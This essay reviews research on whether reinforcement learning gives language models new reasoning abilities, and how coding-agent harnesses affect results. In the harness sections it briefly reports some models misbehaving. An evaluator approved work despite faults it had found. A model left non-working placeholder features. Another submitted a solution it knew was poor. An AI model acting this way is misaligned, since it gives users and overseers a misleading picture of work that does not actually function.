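Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 training steps. After that, the model improved mainly on the problems it was being trained on. By the end, it could solve about 43 fewer of the new problems in 256 attempts than it could before training.

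Average success can rise while the range of solvable problems shrinks. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10 per cent of attempts and another in 1 per cent. Given 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve the easier problem at least once and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the harder one. If training raises the success rate on the easier problem to 90 per cent but lowers it to zero on the harder one, average success rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent with a single attempt but falls from 96 to 50 per cent with 256.

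Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming. A model trained with reinforcement learning on about 12,000 competition problems did better than the starting model when each had only a few attempts, but the starting model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. On one stretch of about fifty LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved. Lucky guesses don't explain these results, because a program has to pass all its tests. However, the starting model had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The results therefore show that reinforcement learning added little to the range of problems the model could solve, but they don't show that the ability came from pre-training.

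They also looked at whether the base model would have written the trained model's solutions itself. For a solution of *T* tokens they calculated its *perplexity*,

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(each token | everything before it)),

which is low when a model finds the text unsurprising. The base model found the trained model's solutions about as unsurprising as the most typical of its own. This evidence covers just two problems.

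By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning stayed well ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts both had. Imitating a stronger model can therefore teach a model a new skill, while training with an outcome reward may only make it more reliable at something it could already do.

Reliability is most of what matters to someone using a coding model. A user who asks for a password reset page needs one that works, and picking it out of 256 attempts would require tests that may not exist. A rise from 10 to 28 per cent in first-attempt success is a large practical gain, even if it adds no ability in Yue's sense.

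The models in Yue and colleagues' experiments wrote one answer and received a score, without running anything or seeing an error message. The researchers suggest that training in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again might produce abilities the base model lacks. Developers now train coding agents this way, so a finding about single answers from 2025 models doesn't establish a limit on what these agents can learn.

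### Planning and carrying out

An accuracy score doesn't show which part of problem-solving has improved. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) tried to separate choosing the steps from carrying them out, which is as close as these studies come to measuring decomposition.

Researchers trained three small Qwen models on mathematics with GRPO and sampled 64 solutions to each test problem. GPT-4.1-mini reduced each reference answer to a list of essential steps, without the working, and checked whether each solution contained all of them. The *plan grade* is the share of solutions that contained every step, and the *execution grade* is the share of those solutions with no error in the working.

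Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, found a valid plan for most problems. It struggled to carry out its plans, which larger models did far better. Reinforcement learning improved execution at every model size, but improved planning less. Qin and colleagues sorted the errors and found that training had removed many in elementary arithmetic and basic logic, but had hardly reduced those in high-school mathematics.

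Some of these errors had trivial causes. On one problem, the chance of a right answer depended heavily on whether the model happened to write "unit" or "block" in its working. Training seems to make solutions less sensitive to such chance differences in wording. It also made success depend less on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

Gains were largest on problems that the model already solved about half the time. Of the problems it had never solved before training, it later solved only two that it had practised and none from the test set.

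Qin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't improve planning, which overstates their finding of a smaller improvement. Planning also had little room to improve, because most of the test problems have a single standard approach with three or four steps, which the models already knew. A software project can have hundreds of steps and many reasonable ways to divide the work, some of which will fail for reasons that appear only later. The experiment therefore can't show how training affects planning when planning is difficult, as Qin and colleagues expect it to be in advanced competition problems.

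They then built an artificial task in which the model has to work out a hidden sequence of actions and apply it. Reinforcement learning again mostly improved execution, but it sometimes also enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. This happened when the researchers removed misleading clues from the training data, reduced the number of possible actions, or supplied four times as many practice problems. The failure to solve new problems therefore depends on the training set-up and is not inherent to reinforcement learning.

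### Putting known skills together

A programmer who can write a database query and send an email may not know how to build a system that does both in the right order. Several studies examine whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, which would be a new ability.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if *f* reverses a string and *g* doubles every letter, then g(f("ab")) is "bbaa". They first taught a model each function separately, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another.

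After this training, the model could work out combinations of functions it had never practised, including chains of more than two. The skill also transferred to a different kind of task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the text of the same data instead produced none of these effects.

The training tasks mattered a great deal. Yuan and colleagues found that when the reinforcement learning used only single functions, the model excelled at those but still couldn't combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics. After practising two skills separately, models often scored above 69 per cent on each, yet in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. By contrast, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves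 the individual skills. It recommends training agents on whole multi-step tasks rather than isolated drills, because agents have less difficulty making a single tool call than using each result to decide the next one.

By the same logic, a model that has practised thousands of short programming exercises may be no better at coordinating a project. If it has practised on whole projects that the developer chose in order to teach coordination, any coordination it learns comes from task shaping. This argument extrapolates from string and arithmetic tasks, and software might behave differently.

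*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that it acknowledges conflicts with Yuan's, though it doesn't settle why. It uses chains of small problems in a restricted form of arithmetic, where each result feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning taught a model to handle chains of three to five parts if the model had already seen worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, reinforcement learning achieved nothing, although the model could do each part separately. One plausible reason for the conflict is that Yuan's model practised on the simplest combinations, while this one had to start with at least three parts and may have succeeded too rarely to learn anything.

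*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused 24 of Yuan's string functions and found that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning substantially improved performance on unseen combinations. Because it studied how the two stages work together, its result is consistent with either account.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, returned to Countdown and drew each solution as a tree, with a branch for each part of the calculation. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and produced tree shapes they hadn't seen. They learned evenly divided calculations such as (a + b) × (c − d) before lopsided ones, and stayed unreliable on those with the more complex part on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)). The reason may be that a model, writing from left to right, has to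 commit to the outer operation before it has worked out the inner one. A programmer who fixes an interface before knowing what the code behind it needs has a similar problem.

### A model whose whole education is known

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers don't know what was in a base model's training data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem by creating all the training data for their small models themselves.

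The base model was pre-trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Copies of it were then trained with reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems each, with a different range of lengths for each copy. The tests covered problems of familiar length, slightly longer ones (11 to 14 operations) that the base model could occasionally solve, and much longer ones (15 to 20) that it almost never could. An answer counted only if every step and the result were right, so that lucky guesses were excluded.

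On problems of familiar length, training raised success on a single attempt but did not change pass@128, whichever range the model had practised on, as Yue and colleagues had reported. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 per cent when the practice problems had 11 to 14 operations. Practice on problems that were already familiar or much too hard did not bring such gains.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability if pre-training has left something to learn and the practice problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. They think earlier studies disagreed because their tasks differed in these respects. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily. Yuan and colleagues used functions that no base model had encountered, and they likewise argue that earlier findings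 of no added ability hold only where the base model already does well.

The arithmetic of GRPO helps explain why the edge matters. Since rewards count only relative to the group's average, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail or all succeed. Zhang and colleagues drew six attempts per problem. If each succeeds with probability *p*, the share of problems from which the model can learn is

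1 − p⁶ − (1 − p)⁶.

That is 74 per cent when *p* is 0.2, 26 per cent when *p* is 0.95, and 0.6 per cent when *p* is 0.001. A developer who wants a model to gain new abilities this way has to keep finding harder problems as the model improves, which is itself a form of task shaping.

The study offers some evidence that the gains on long problems came from more than repeating familiar solutions. The researchers compared the structure of the model's correct solutions in one setting with the structures it had seen in another. The model mostly reused familiar structures on short problems, but on longer ones it produced more structures unlike any in the other setting.

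Adding a mid-training stage made reinforcement learning work better still. The text for this stage consisted of worked problems at the edge of the model's competence, the same range that reinforcement learning would use. To compare the stages fairly, Zhang and colleagues converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of ordinary training tokens:

T_RL ≈ (5/3) · N · r · L,

where *N* is the number of problems, *r* the six attempts at each, and *L* the 2,048 tokens allowed per attempt. Each problem therefore costs as much as 20,480 tokens of mid-training. They then divided one fixed budget between the two stages in different proportions.

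For problems slightly beyond the familiar range, the best first attempts came from spending most of the computing budget on mid-training and a fifth on reinforcement learning. The hardest problems needed a modest amount of mid-training followed by a lot of reinforcement learning. On those problems, combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent using the same amount of computation.

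Such a model's abilities come partly from worked examples selected to prepare it for the last stage of training. Someone who observed only that stage would see the model gain abilities under a plain outcome reward and might say they had emerged. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mid-training may also explain why Qwen models respond so much better to reinforcement learning than Llama models do. They cite work in which Llama models did about as well as Qwen after mid-training on structured reasoning, which agrees with what Gandhi and colleagues found using documents rich in reasoning habits.

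Sound reasoning was partly a by-product of rewarding correct final answers, but rewarding correct steps as well produced more of it. The added reward improved first-attempt success on the longest problems by 4 to 5 per cent, and the models took fewer invalid shortcuts to right answers.

The exact thresholds probably don't carry over from such tiny models, but the conditions are still persuasive. They explain results that seemed to conflict, and the calculation above gives a reason to expect something similar in larger models.

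### From contest problems to real projects

Competitive programming falls between abstract reasoning and software work. It requires working code, but the problems are short and exactly stated, and each program usually fits in one file. If reasoning carried over easily to software work, models that excel at contests should also be good at changing real projects.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, report results that allow a rough check of whether reasoning gains carry over to software work. Their model, from Nvidia, uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, yet it reached gold-medal level at the 2025 international olympiads in both mathematics and informatics. They compared it with three other open models on tests including AIME, a mathematics competition; Terminal Bench, a set of jobs done through a command line; and SWE-bench, where the models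 worked as autonomous agents in the OpenHands harness.

| Model | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano (30 billion) | 89.1% | 68.3% | 38.8% | 8.5% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (30 billion) | 92.4% | 87.2% | 50.2% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5 (35 billion) | 91.9% | 74.6% | 69.2% | 40.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion) | 90.2% | 78.7% | 60.5% | 31.0% |

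Nemotron-Cascade 2 is clearly the best of the four at contest programming but only third at software work. Qwen3.5, which also uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, trails it by nearly 13 points on LiveCodeBench but leads it by 19 on SWE-bench. Their mathematics scores are almost the same. Better reasoning of the kind these contests measure therefore doesn't explain why Qwen3.5 is better at repairing real projects.

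Because their model did worse on agent tasks and knowledge tests, the Nvidia researchers call for more knowledge-rich pre-training and more reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Shortfalls in these two areas would help explain the gap, since finding a fault in a large project depends on knowing its libraries and conventions, and on searching, running and revising over many turns, which a contest seldom requires. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributes, because the models differ in their whole training. Some of the rivals' scores are also their developers' own figures, possibly from different settings.

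Comparing Nemotron-Cascade 2 with Nemotron-3-Nano removes one of those differences, since they share a base model. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 19 points higher on LiveCodeBench and 11 points higher on SWE-bench, so later training alone can produce a large improvement in software work from an unchanged base. The SWE-bench gain can't be credited to transfer from reasoning alone, because the later training combined practice in mathematics and contests with direct training on software work. The fine-tuning examples included work by software agents and command-line agents. Reinforcement learning included a two-part software stage, with one part based on the fixed repair steps of Agentless and the other judging an agent's changes by running code.

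Even the model's mathematical training included more than practice at finding answers. The fine-tuning data contained about 410,000 examples of writing proofs, 400,000 of verifying them, and 676,000 of choosing among candidate answers. A developer who assembles such data is deliberately training a model to judge mathematical work. If the model later turned out to be good at reviewing code, it would be misleading to attribute that to "better general reasoning".

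### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described here trained a model on mathematics alone and then measured how well it broke down, specified or reviewed a software project. Yue and colleagues tested programming in models trained on programming, and Nemotron-Cascade 2 was trained on all kinds of task together. The other experiments covered only puzzles, strings and arithmetic.

A direct test would train two copies of a base model, neither of them on software tasks. One copy would get reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the control copy would get the same amount of training on something that needs little reasoning. The tools for measuring the result largely exist. Both copies could write program outlines and question a simulated client, and a third, unchanged model could build the software from what they produced. Both copies could also review a mixture of sound and faulty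 code changes.

Each test would have to run both with and without a prompt asking for the skill. The copy trained on mathematics might write a better outline than the other copy when asked for one, but still start coding without an outline when asked only for a password reset page.

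## What do models do when the harness is removed?

Anyone with access to a finished model can run it with less of its harness and see which of the four skills disappear. This takes much less compute than retraining a model, but it measures the model's habits without showing where they came from.

### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

In March 2026 Anthropic published an engineer's account of building a harness for whole applications and then taking it apart. The harness gave separate jobs to three instances of Claude.

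The *planner* expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The engineer told it to be ambitious about features but to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in those would spread to everything built on them. The *generator* wrote the code in "sprints", one feature at a time. The *evaluator* clicked through the running application as a user would, reported bugs, and scored each sprint on criteria such as functionality and code quality. If any score fell below its threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received detailed feedback.

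Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the two instances revised the proposal until they agreed. Before writing any code for a password reset, for example, they might agree that the link must fail the second time someone opens it. The harness therefore prompted for a specification twice, first for the whole product and then for each part.

The engineer gave Claude Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request for a program that lets people make simple video games, once in this harness and once as a single agent. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't work because the characters didn't respond to the player's controls. In the harness, the planner turned the sentence into 16 features spread over ten sprints, and the program's games were playable, though one level had a wall too high to jump over. The harness version cost over 20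 times as much. It had more features partly because the engineer had asked for ambition, but the working controls were a real improvement.

The evaluator was a poor reviewer at first. It found real faults but then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway, and it seldom tested unusual cases. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong, and rewrote its prompt. Rewriting the prompt didn't change the model's weights, so Opus 4.5 could already review more strictly than it did by default. The engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator criticise its own work, which resembles the blind spot that Tsui measured.

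### Removing one part at a time

The engineer first tried to simplify the harness by removing so much at once that the results got worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time. Meanwhile, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, which it described as better at planning, long tasks and code review.

| Part of the harness | What it supplied | What happened |
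|---|---|---|
| Context resets, which hand the work to a fresh instance with written notes | Space in the context | Already dropped for Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | Decomposition | Dropped for Opus 4.6, which then built coherently for over two hours |
| Planner | Specification | Kept, because without it the generator started coding with no specification and built fewer features |
| Evaluator | Review | Moved from every sprint to the end of the build, where it still found missing features |

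The resets had compensated for Claude Sonnet 4.5's habit of hurrying to finish when its context was running out. Opus 4.5 didn't do this, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

After the sprints were dropped, the generator may still have divided the work in its own reasoning, since the logs show that it planned the application well.

The planner's case shows that a model can be able to write a specification without doing so by default. Claude wrote an ambitious one when told to, but went straight to coding when given only the user's request. MiniMax trains its models to write specifications unprompted, and a month earlier it had claimed that M2.5 does this before it starts coding.

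To test the simplified harness, the engineer asked for a browser-based music production program. The build took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator reported that users couldn't move audio clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In a second round, it found that the record button switched on and off but recorded nothing. Claude had left similar placeholders in the Bun port. On easier builds, which Opus 4.6 could handle reliably alone, the evaluator was no longer worth its cost.

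### How much a few builds can show

One engineer designed this harness, chose the tasks and judged the results. A single successful build shows that something can happen but says little about how often. If a model succeeds in all of *n* builds, the lowest true success rate that is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent level is

0.05^(1/n),

which is 5 per cent for one build and 37 per cent for three.

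The comparison between the two models is weaker still, because Opus 4.5 built the game maker and Opus 4.6 built the music program. The engineer also describes no build in which Opus 4.5 worked without sprints but kept the rest of the harness, so it might have managed without them too.

The evaluator's findings are more solid than the claim that the generator built too little without the planner, because anyone can test whether a record button works. How much the generator should build depends on what the user wanted. Someone who asks for a password reset page may not want fifteen other features.

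### Minimal harnesses on standard tasks

Bug repairs allow firmer comparisons because there are hundreds of them, each with tests. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team announced that mini-SWE-agent, a 100-line Python harness, had solved 65 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. The model writes a command, receives its output and writes the next one. SWE-bench uses this loop to compare models on equal terms, without special tools or the fixed steps that Agentless imposed.

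The harness is about 9,000 lines long, according to Willison (2026) in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, so the hundred-line figure presumably covers only the central loop. It also gives every model the same prompt. A good score therefore shows that a model can manage without programmed steps, but not that it worked without guidance.

The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares scores from mini-SWE-agent with scores from the developers' own harnesses. It includes three Claude models with both scores. The last column below shows the gap between the two scores as a share of the problems the model failed to solve with mini-SWE-agent.

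| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's harness | Gap | Gap as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 points | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 points | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 points | 18% |

The gap shrank by more than half, but this overstates how much less newer models depend on their harness. Newer models also fail on fewer problems, so a harness has fewer failures to prevent. As a share of those failures, the gap fell only from 23 to 18 per cent. The developers' scores come from their own runs, which may also have differed in other ways.

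Later models score even higher with the minimal harness, with the survey listing 82.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 82.6 per cent for GPT-5.5. However, in results Willison reported in February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 75.6 per cent, slightly below Opus 4.5. Whatever allowed Opus 4.6 to work for hours without sprints evidently made little difference to short repairs.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests longer work by giving a model a chain of requests that all change the same project. Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash each worked in mini-SWE-agent and in three fuller harnesses (OpenAI's Codex CLI, the OpenHands SDK and pi). No model completed more chains in a fuller harness than in mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent's lead ranged from zero to 29 percentage points, and seven of the twelve differences could have been chance. More tools can evidently hinder some models.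 GLM-5.3-Flash did worse in all three fuller harnesses, where its rate of breaking things that had worked rose from 26 per cent to between 36 and 62 per cent.

A harness can be larger without doing more of the model's reasoning. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, finds that much of Codex's roughly one million lines goes into safety, the user interface and support for extensions. For instance, Codex confines the model's commands to a protected area of the computer, whereas mini-SWE-agent runs them without that protection. A company may have good reasons to want this protection even if it doesn't raise benchmark scores.

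### METR's comparison

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the research organisation METR, compares the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI sell with general ones. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

METR tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and then looks at the result. It tested GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own harness. To compare the harnesses, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

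Anthropic's product was more elaborate than the harness METR compared it with, but OpenAI's product, Codex, was simpler than its counterpart, Triframe. Before every action, Triframe has one subagent suggest a strategy, several propose actions, and others rate them. Codex runs a comparatively simple loop, though it has a longer prompt and a better tool for editing files. The GPT-5 result suggests that leaving out Triframe's built-in planning and review did no clear harm, at least when Codex's own prompt took their place.

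Both product harnesses prompt the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. In one run, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised only at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR's author suspects that the model is reluctant to uncheck items it has ticked off. If so, the to-do list can hinder the model from correcting its work.

In a further test, METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens, and the result barely changed. But the tasks ran without a user, and people mostly use these products interactively. METR also used the general GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had adapted to Codex and may benefit more from it.

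### When a better harness helps a lot

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, got very different results from two harnesses with the same models. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how an old and a new version of the company's agent swarm rebuilt the database program SQLite in Rust from 835 pages of documentation. In the new swarm, only planner agents divide up the job and only worker agents write code. A test suite the agents didn't know about measured how much of the database worked.

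Cursor tried four combinations of models, and the new swarm did better than the old one with all four. After four hours, the new swarm had passed between 73 and 85 per cent of the tests, and the old one between 11 and 77 per cent. The difference was greatest when Grok 4.5 did all the jobs.

| Runs with Grok 4.5 | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Paused before two hours | Four hours |
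| Conflicts between agents' changes | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |

Lin blames much of this on "split-brain" design, in which two planners unknowingly build the same thing in different ways. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the remedies are to have agents record their decisions in shared design documents, a neutral agent resolve conflicting changes, and another agent split up files that have grown too large. The same models divided the work far better when they could find out what other planners had decided. Ruan and colleagues' subagents also did best when they received well-chosen context.

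The old and new swarms differed more than their test scores show. With Claude Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's own model Composer 2.5 as worker, both eventually passed every test, but the old swarm's database engine took 64,305 lines of code and the new one's took 9,908.

The experiment compares two elaborate harnesses and includes no score for a single agent in a minimal one. It therefore shows that bad coordination hurts results, but not that a swarm is better than one agent. Cursor sells the product it was testing, and Lin's account seems to rest on one run for each combination. The experiment also suggests that newer models don't always need less help from their harness. Cursor had wanted to include the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but used GPT-5.5 instead because Sol fell into runaway loops under prompts that suited the other models.

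Harnesses also mattered in other tests of single agents. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) ran three models in seven general-purpose harnesses with the same tasks and time limits, and each model's success and cost varied substantially with the harness. Scores on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page rose significantly when it moved to a new version in February 2026, but Epoch had changed the harness, the test environments and the token limits all at once.

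Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the size of the job and the quality of the harness. A capable model can often fix one bug with only a command line, so a more elaborate harness adds little and may do harm. Building a database with many agents at once requires coordination that no single instance can provide. Anthropic's engineer similarly noticed that the evaluator remained useful only on work near the limit of what the model could do alone.

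### Better reasoning, or practice inside a harness?

A new model may review its code in a minimal harness because it reasons better than its predecessor and can work out that a review is needed. It may also review its code out of habit, because its developer trained it in a harness that always called for a review. Removing the harness can't distinguish between these explanations, since the model would review its code in both cases.

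A model that has always had a particular editing tool or a separate reviewer during training may do badly without them. Its success in an unfamiliar harness is therefore better evidence of a general skill than its success in the harness it trained in.

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, looked for such effects. They further trained one fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B on recorded attempts at software repairs from four harnesses, then tested the resulting models in those four and in a minimal harness left out of the training. A model that improved only in the four familiar harnesses had probably learned to use their tools, whereas one that also improved in the minimal harness had probably learned something more general.

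They compared two ways of deciding how strongly each attempt should push the model:

within = (r − average for this task in this harness) / spread

across = (r − average for this task in all harnesses) / spread,

where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the spread is the standard deviation of the rewards being averaged. Suppose four attempts at a task all succeed in one harness and four all fail in another. The first formula gives every attempt zero, so the model learns nothing from the task. The second gives +1 to the successes and −1 to the failures. The model then has more to learn from, but part of the lesson may be about how to use the better harness.

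| Change in repairs solved, compared with no reinforcement learning | Four familiar harnesses | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing attempts within each harness | +0.48 points | −0.03 points |
| Comparing attempts across harnesses | +0.77 points | +0.13 points |

The gains are tiny, and even the largest could be due to chance, though the pattern is what one would expect if the models had mainly learned to use the familiar tools. The choice of harness mattered much more, with average success ranging from 2.1 per cent in Aider to 9.3 per cent in OpenHands. It also largely determined how the models worked. The mix of searching, editing and testing varied at least 59 times as much between harnesses as between the trained and untrained models in the same harness, on a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

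These models solved only about 6 per cent of the problems, so the results may not apply to models that solve over 80 per cent. Le and colleagues also did not train a copy in just one harness, so they could not measure the benefit of using several. The models learned from fixed recordings, whereas developers usually train a model on new attempts that it makes as it improves.

According to Le and colleagues, Moonshot varied the harness while training Kimi K3, the successor to K2.5. A model trained this way may do well in a minimal harness because it has practised adapting to different ones. Good results, even in an unfamiliar harness, would then be weaker evidence of general reasoning.

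### Models that write their own harness

Ornith trains its open models to produce part of the harness themselves. For Ornith-1.0, it used reinforcement learning to improve both the model's solutions and the "scaffold" that guides them. In Ornith-1.5, the model also invents the training tasks (Ornith, 2026). For each task, it writes a scaffold with instructions, tools, a strategy for dividing the work and a way of organising it, then attempts a solution. The reward from the attempt feeds back into all three steps.

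An invented task earns

R_task = V · D · N,

where V is high if the task makes sense and its solutions can be checked, N is high if it differs from earlier tasks, and D depends on its difficulty:

D = exp(−(p − 0.2)² / 2σ²).

Here *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as *p* moves away from the target of 20 per cent. With an illustrative σ of 0.2, D is 1 for a task that the model solves 20 per cent of the time, 0.32 at 50 per cent and 0.01 at 80 per cent. As the model improves, it has to generate harder tasks to earn the same reward, which keeps it near what Zhang and colleagues call its edge of competence.

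The harness is rewarded separately for fitting the task, grading solutions faithfully and resisting cheating. These conditions mostly concern checking the work. Dividing a task well seems to be rewarded only when it leads to more successful attempts, much as outlines were in DecompRL.

Ornith's developer trained its models to do organising work that programmers used to build into the harness. If an Ornith model organises a job well in a minimal harness, better reasoning may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. By Ornith's own figures, its largest model scores 86.1 on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark, against 85.0 for Claude Opus 4.8, and 56.0 on DeepSWE, against 59.0 for Opus. Those scores don't show how much the model gained from learning to write scaffolds.

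### What developers disclose about their products

OpenAI and Cursor both say they train models for their own coding products. OpenAI's most detailed statements are about GPT-5-Codex and its successor GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI describes in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025). Cursor describes its training in its *Composer 2 technical report*, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company followed the same recipe for Composer 2.5. The table doesn't cover system cards from Anthropic or Google, which may contain more detail.

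| Developer | Model | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5-Codex | Built specifically for Codex; trained to review code and to run commands to verify its output |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Trained to continue a task across several context windows, and on tasks meant to make it a better collaborator in Codex CLI |
| Cursor | Composer | Could use any tool in Cursor's harness during reinforcement learning |
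| Cursor | Composer 2 and 2.5 | Reinforcement learning with tools and a harness that match the product's |
| Anthropic | Claude | Its two posts on harnesses don't describe the models' training; system cards not checked |
| Google | Gemini | Not checked |

The statement about verifying output is the most relevant to the four skills, because in it OpenAI says it trained the behaviour. If GPT-5-Codex tests its work in a minimal harness without being prompted to, that habit is at least partly intended. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) adds that the model and its predecessors were trained on tasks such as writing pull requests and reviewing code. Neither statement describes the rewards used in training, and OpenAI may have trained its later models differently.

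During training, Cursor's first Composer could edit code, search projects and run terminal commands through the product's harness, according to the announcement Willison quotes. Cursor has since continued reinforcement learning with versions of Composer in real use. This kind of training can fit a model closely to one product.

OpenAI recommends both of its models only for coding in Codex or similar environments, but a later model, GPT-5.3 Codex, also did well outside Codex. In the survey's results for mini-SWE-agent, it solved 78.0 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as the 78.2 per cent for GPT-5.4. Codex and mini-SWE-agent both let the model work through a command line, so the result doesn't show how it would perform in a very different harness.

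GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how training can take over work that a harness used to do. When a session nears the limit of its context, Codex *compacts* it by discarding much of the history and keeping the most important parts. A harness can do this with any model, but OpenAI describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model "natively trained" to work this way. OpenAI reports that the model has worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours. Opus 4.5 also handled long sessions better than its predecessor, so Anthropic could replace context resets with ordinary compaction. Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.5 for this too, or the improvement may have come with better general ability. Anthropic doesn't say which in its two posts on harnesses.
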